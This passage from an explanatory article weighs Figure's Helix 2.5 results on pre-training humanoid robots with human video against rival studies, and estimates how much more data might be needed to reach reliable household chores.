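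Figure's result is harder to reconcile with Levine's view. Helix 2.5 was pre-trained from random values on human video alone, and still gained a great deal once it had some task data. Zheng and colleagues likewise used only four hours of robot recordings between the human video and the task demonstrations. Perhaps a few robot recordings are enough when there is plenty of human video and the robot's hands resemble a person's. The Physical Intelligence study used grippers that do not resemble human hands, and its models saw only tens of hours of human video. Xiaomi's work challenges Levine's view less, because its second stage included 7,200 hours of robot data, about eighteen times as much as π0.5 had from mobile robots in homes.

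None of these groups compared human recordings with robot recordings at equal cost. An informative experiment would spend the same budget on each, train a separate model on each, and test both models in the same unseen homes. Human video is much cheaper per hour, so it could produce the better model even if each hour improved performance far less.

Jin's warning about slight changes is an objection to pre-training itself. In Figure's test, however, a pre-trained robot often succeeded despite a change of home and objects. It also failed 183 times out of 420, and it could not learn from those failures because Figure kept its policies fixed throughout. A home robot could also practise on the spot, as the Carnegie Mellon robot did, so that pre-training makes it useful on the first day and practice makes it reliable by the end of the week.

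### What the companies expect

At the end of Figure's video, Adcock draws a simpler conclusion from Helix 2.5: "It's time to scale up." TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026), a summary of a February interview, reports that Figure planned to spend at least $100 million on data in 2026 and saw data as the main obstacle to general-purpose robots. By September the company had committed $3.5 billion to computing for Helix.

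Index is growing fast enough to change the argument about the 100,000-year data gap. Figure reports that it gained about 35 minutes of human experience every second in September. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, puts the rate at 55 minutes. At those rates, collecting 100,000 years of video would take between 30 and 48 years, and less if growth continues. However, Index is video without motor commands, which is not the kind of data Goldberg's estimate concerned.

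Figure's main argument for spending more is its scaling law. Figure trained four models on different amounts of Index data, from one eighth of a set to all of it, then fine-tuned each on the same task data. The error in predicting the robot's next movements fell smoothly with each doubling of the Index data. Figure used the three smaller models to predict the largest model's error to four decimal places before training it. As with language models, this is a good reason to expect that more data will keep lowering the prediction error for a while.

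The law does not predict success in homes. Figure measured success only with all of its pre-training and with none, so its results cannot show how fast success will rise or where it will level off. The Tsinghua team's warning that prediction error can be a poor guide to robot performance also applies here, though Zheng and colleagues found the two moved closely together.

Koetsier asks whether Figure can reach 95% within a few months. To put away all of about fourteen toys in 95% of trials, a robot would have to cut its failure rate per toy from about 6% to 0.4%, roughly a seventeenfold reduction. If failures fell with the variety of training data as slowly as in the Tsinghua mouse task, this would take about 200 times as much variety, and folding all four towels in 95% of trials would take about 60 times as much. These are crude estimates that apply a law from one system to another, and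 better algorithms or practice in the home could make the improvement much faster. But they suggest that going from 56% to 95% may take much longer than going from 8% to 56%, even if the method keeps working.

Figure's write-up makes more cautious claims than the forecasts around it. The company describes Helix 2.5 as first evidence that a robot can learn whole-body skills from human experience and use them in new places, and it states that general-purpose humanoids remain an unsolved problem. Outsiders could test the larger claim by choosing the chores after Figure had fixed the model, so that the company could not collect task data for them. Testing thirty new chores in thirty new homes would provide evidence about generalisation to both new chores and new homes.
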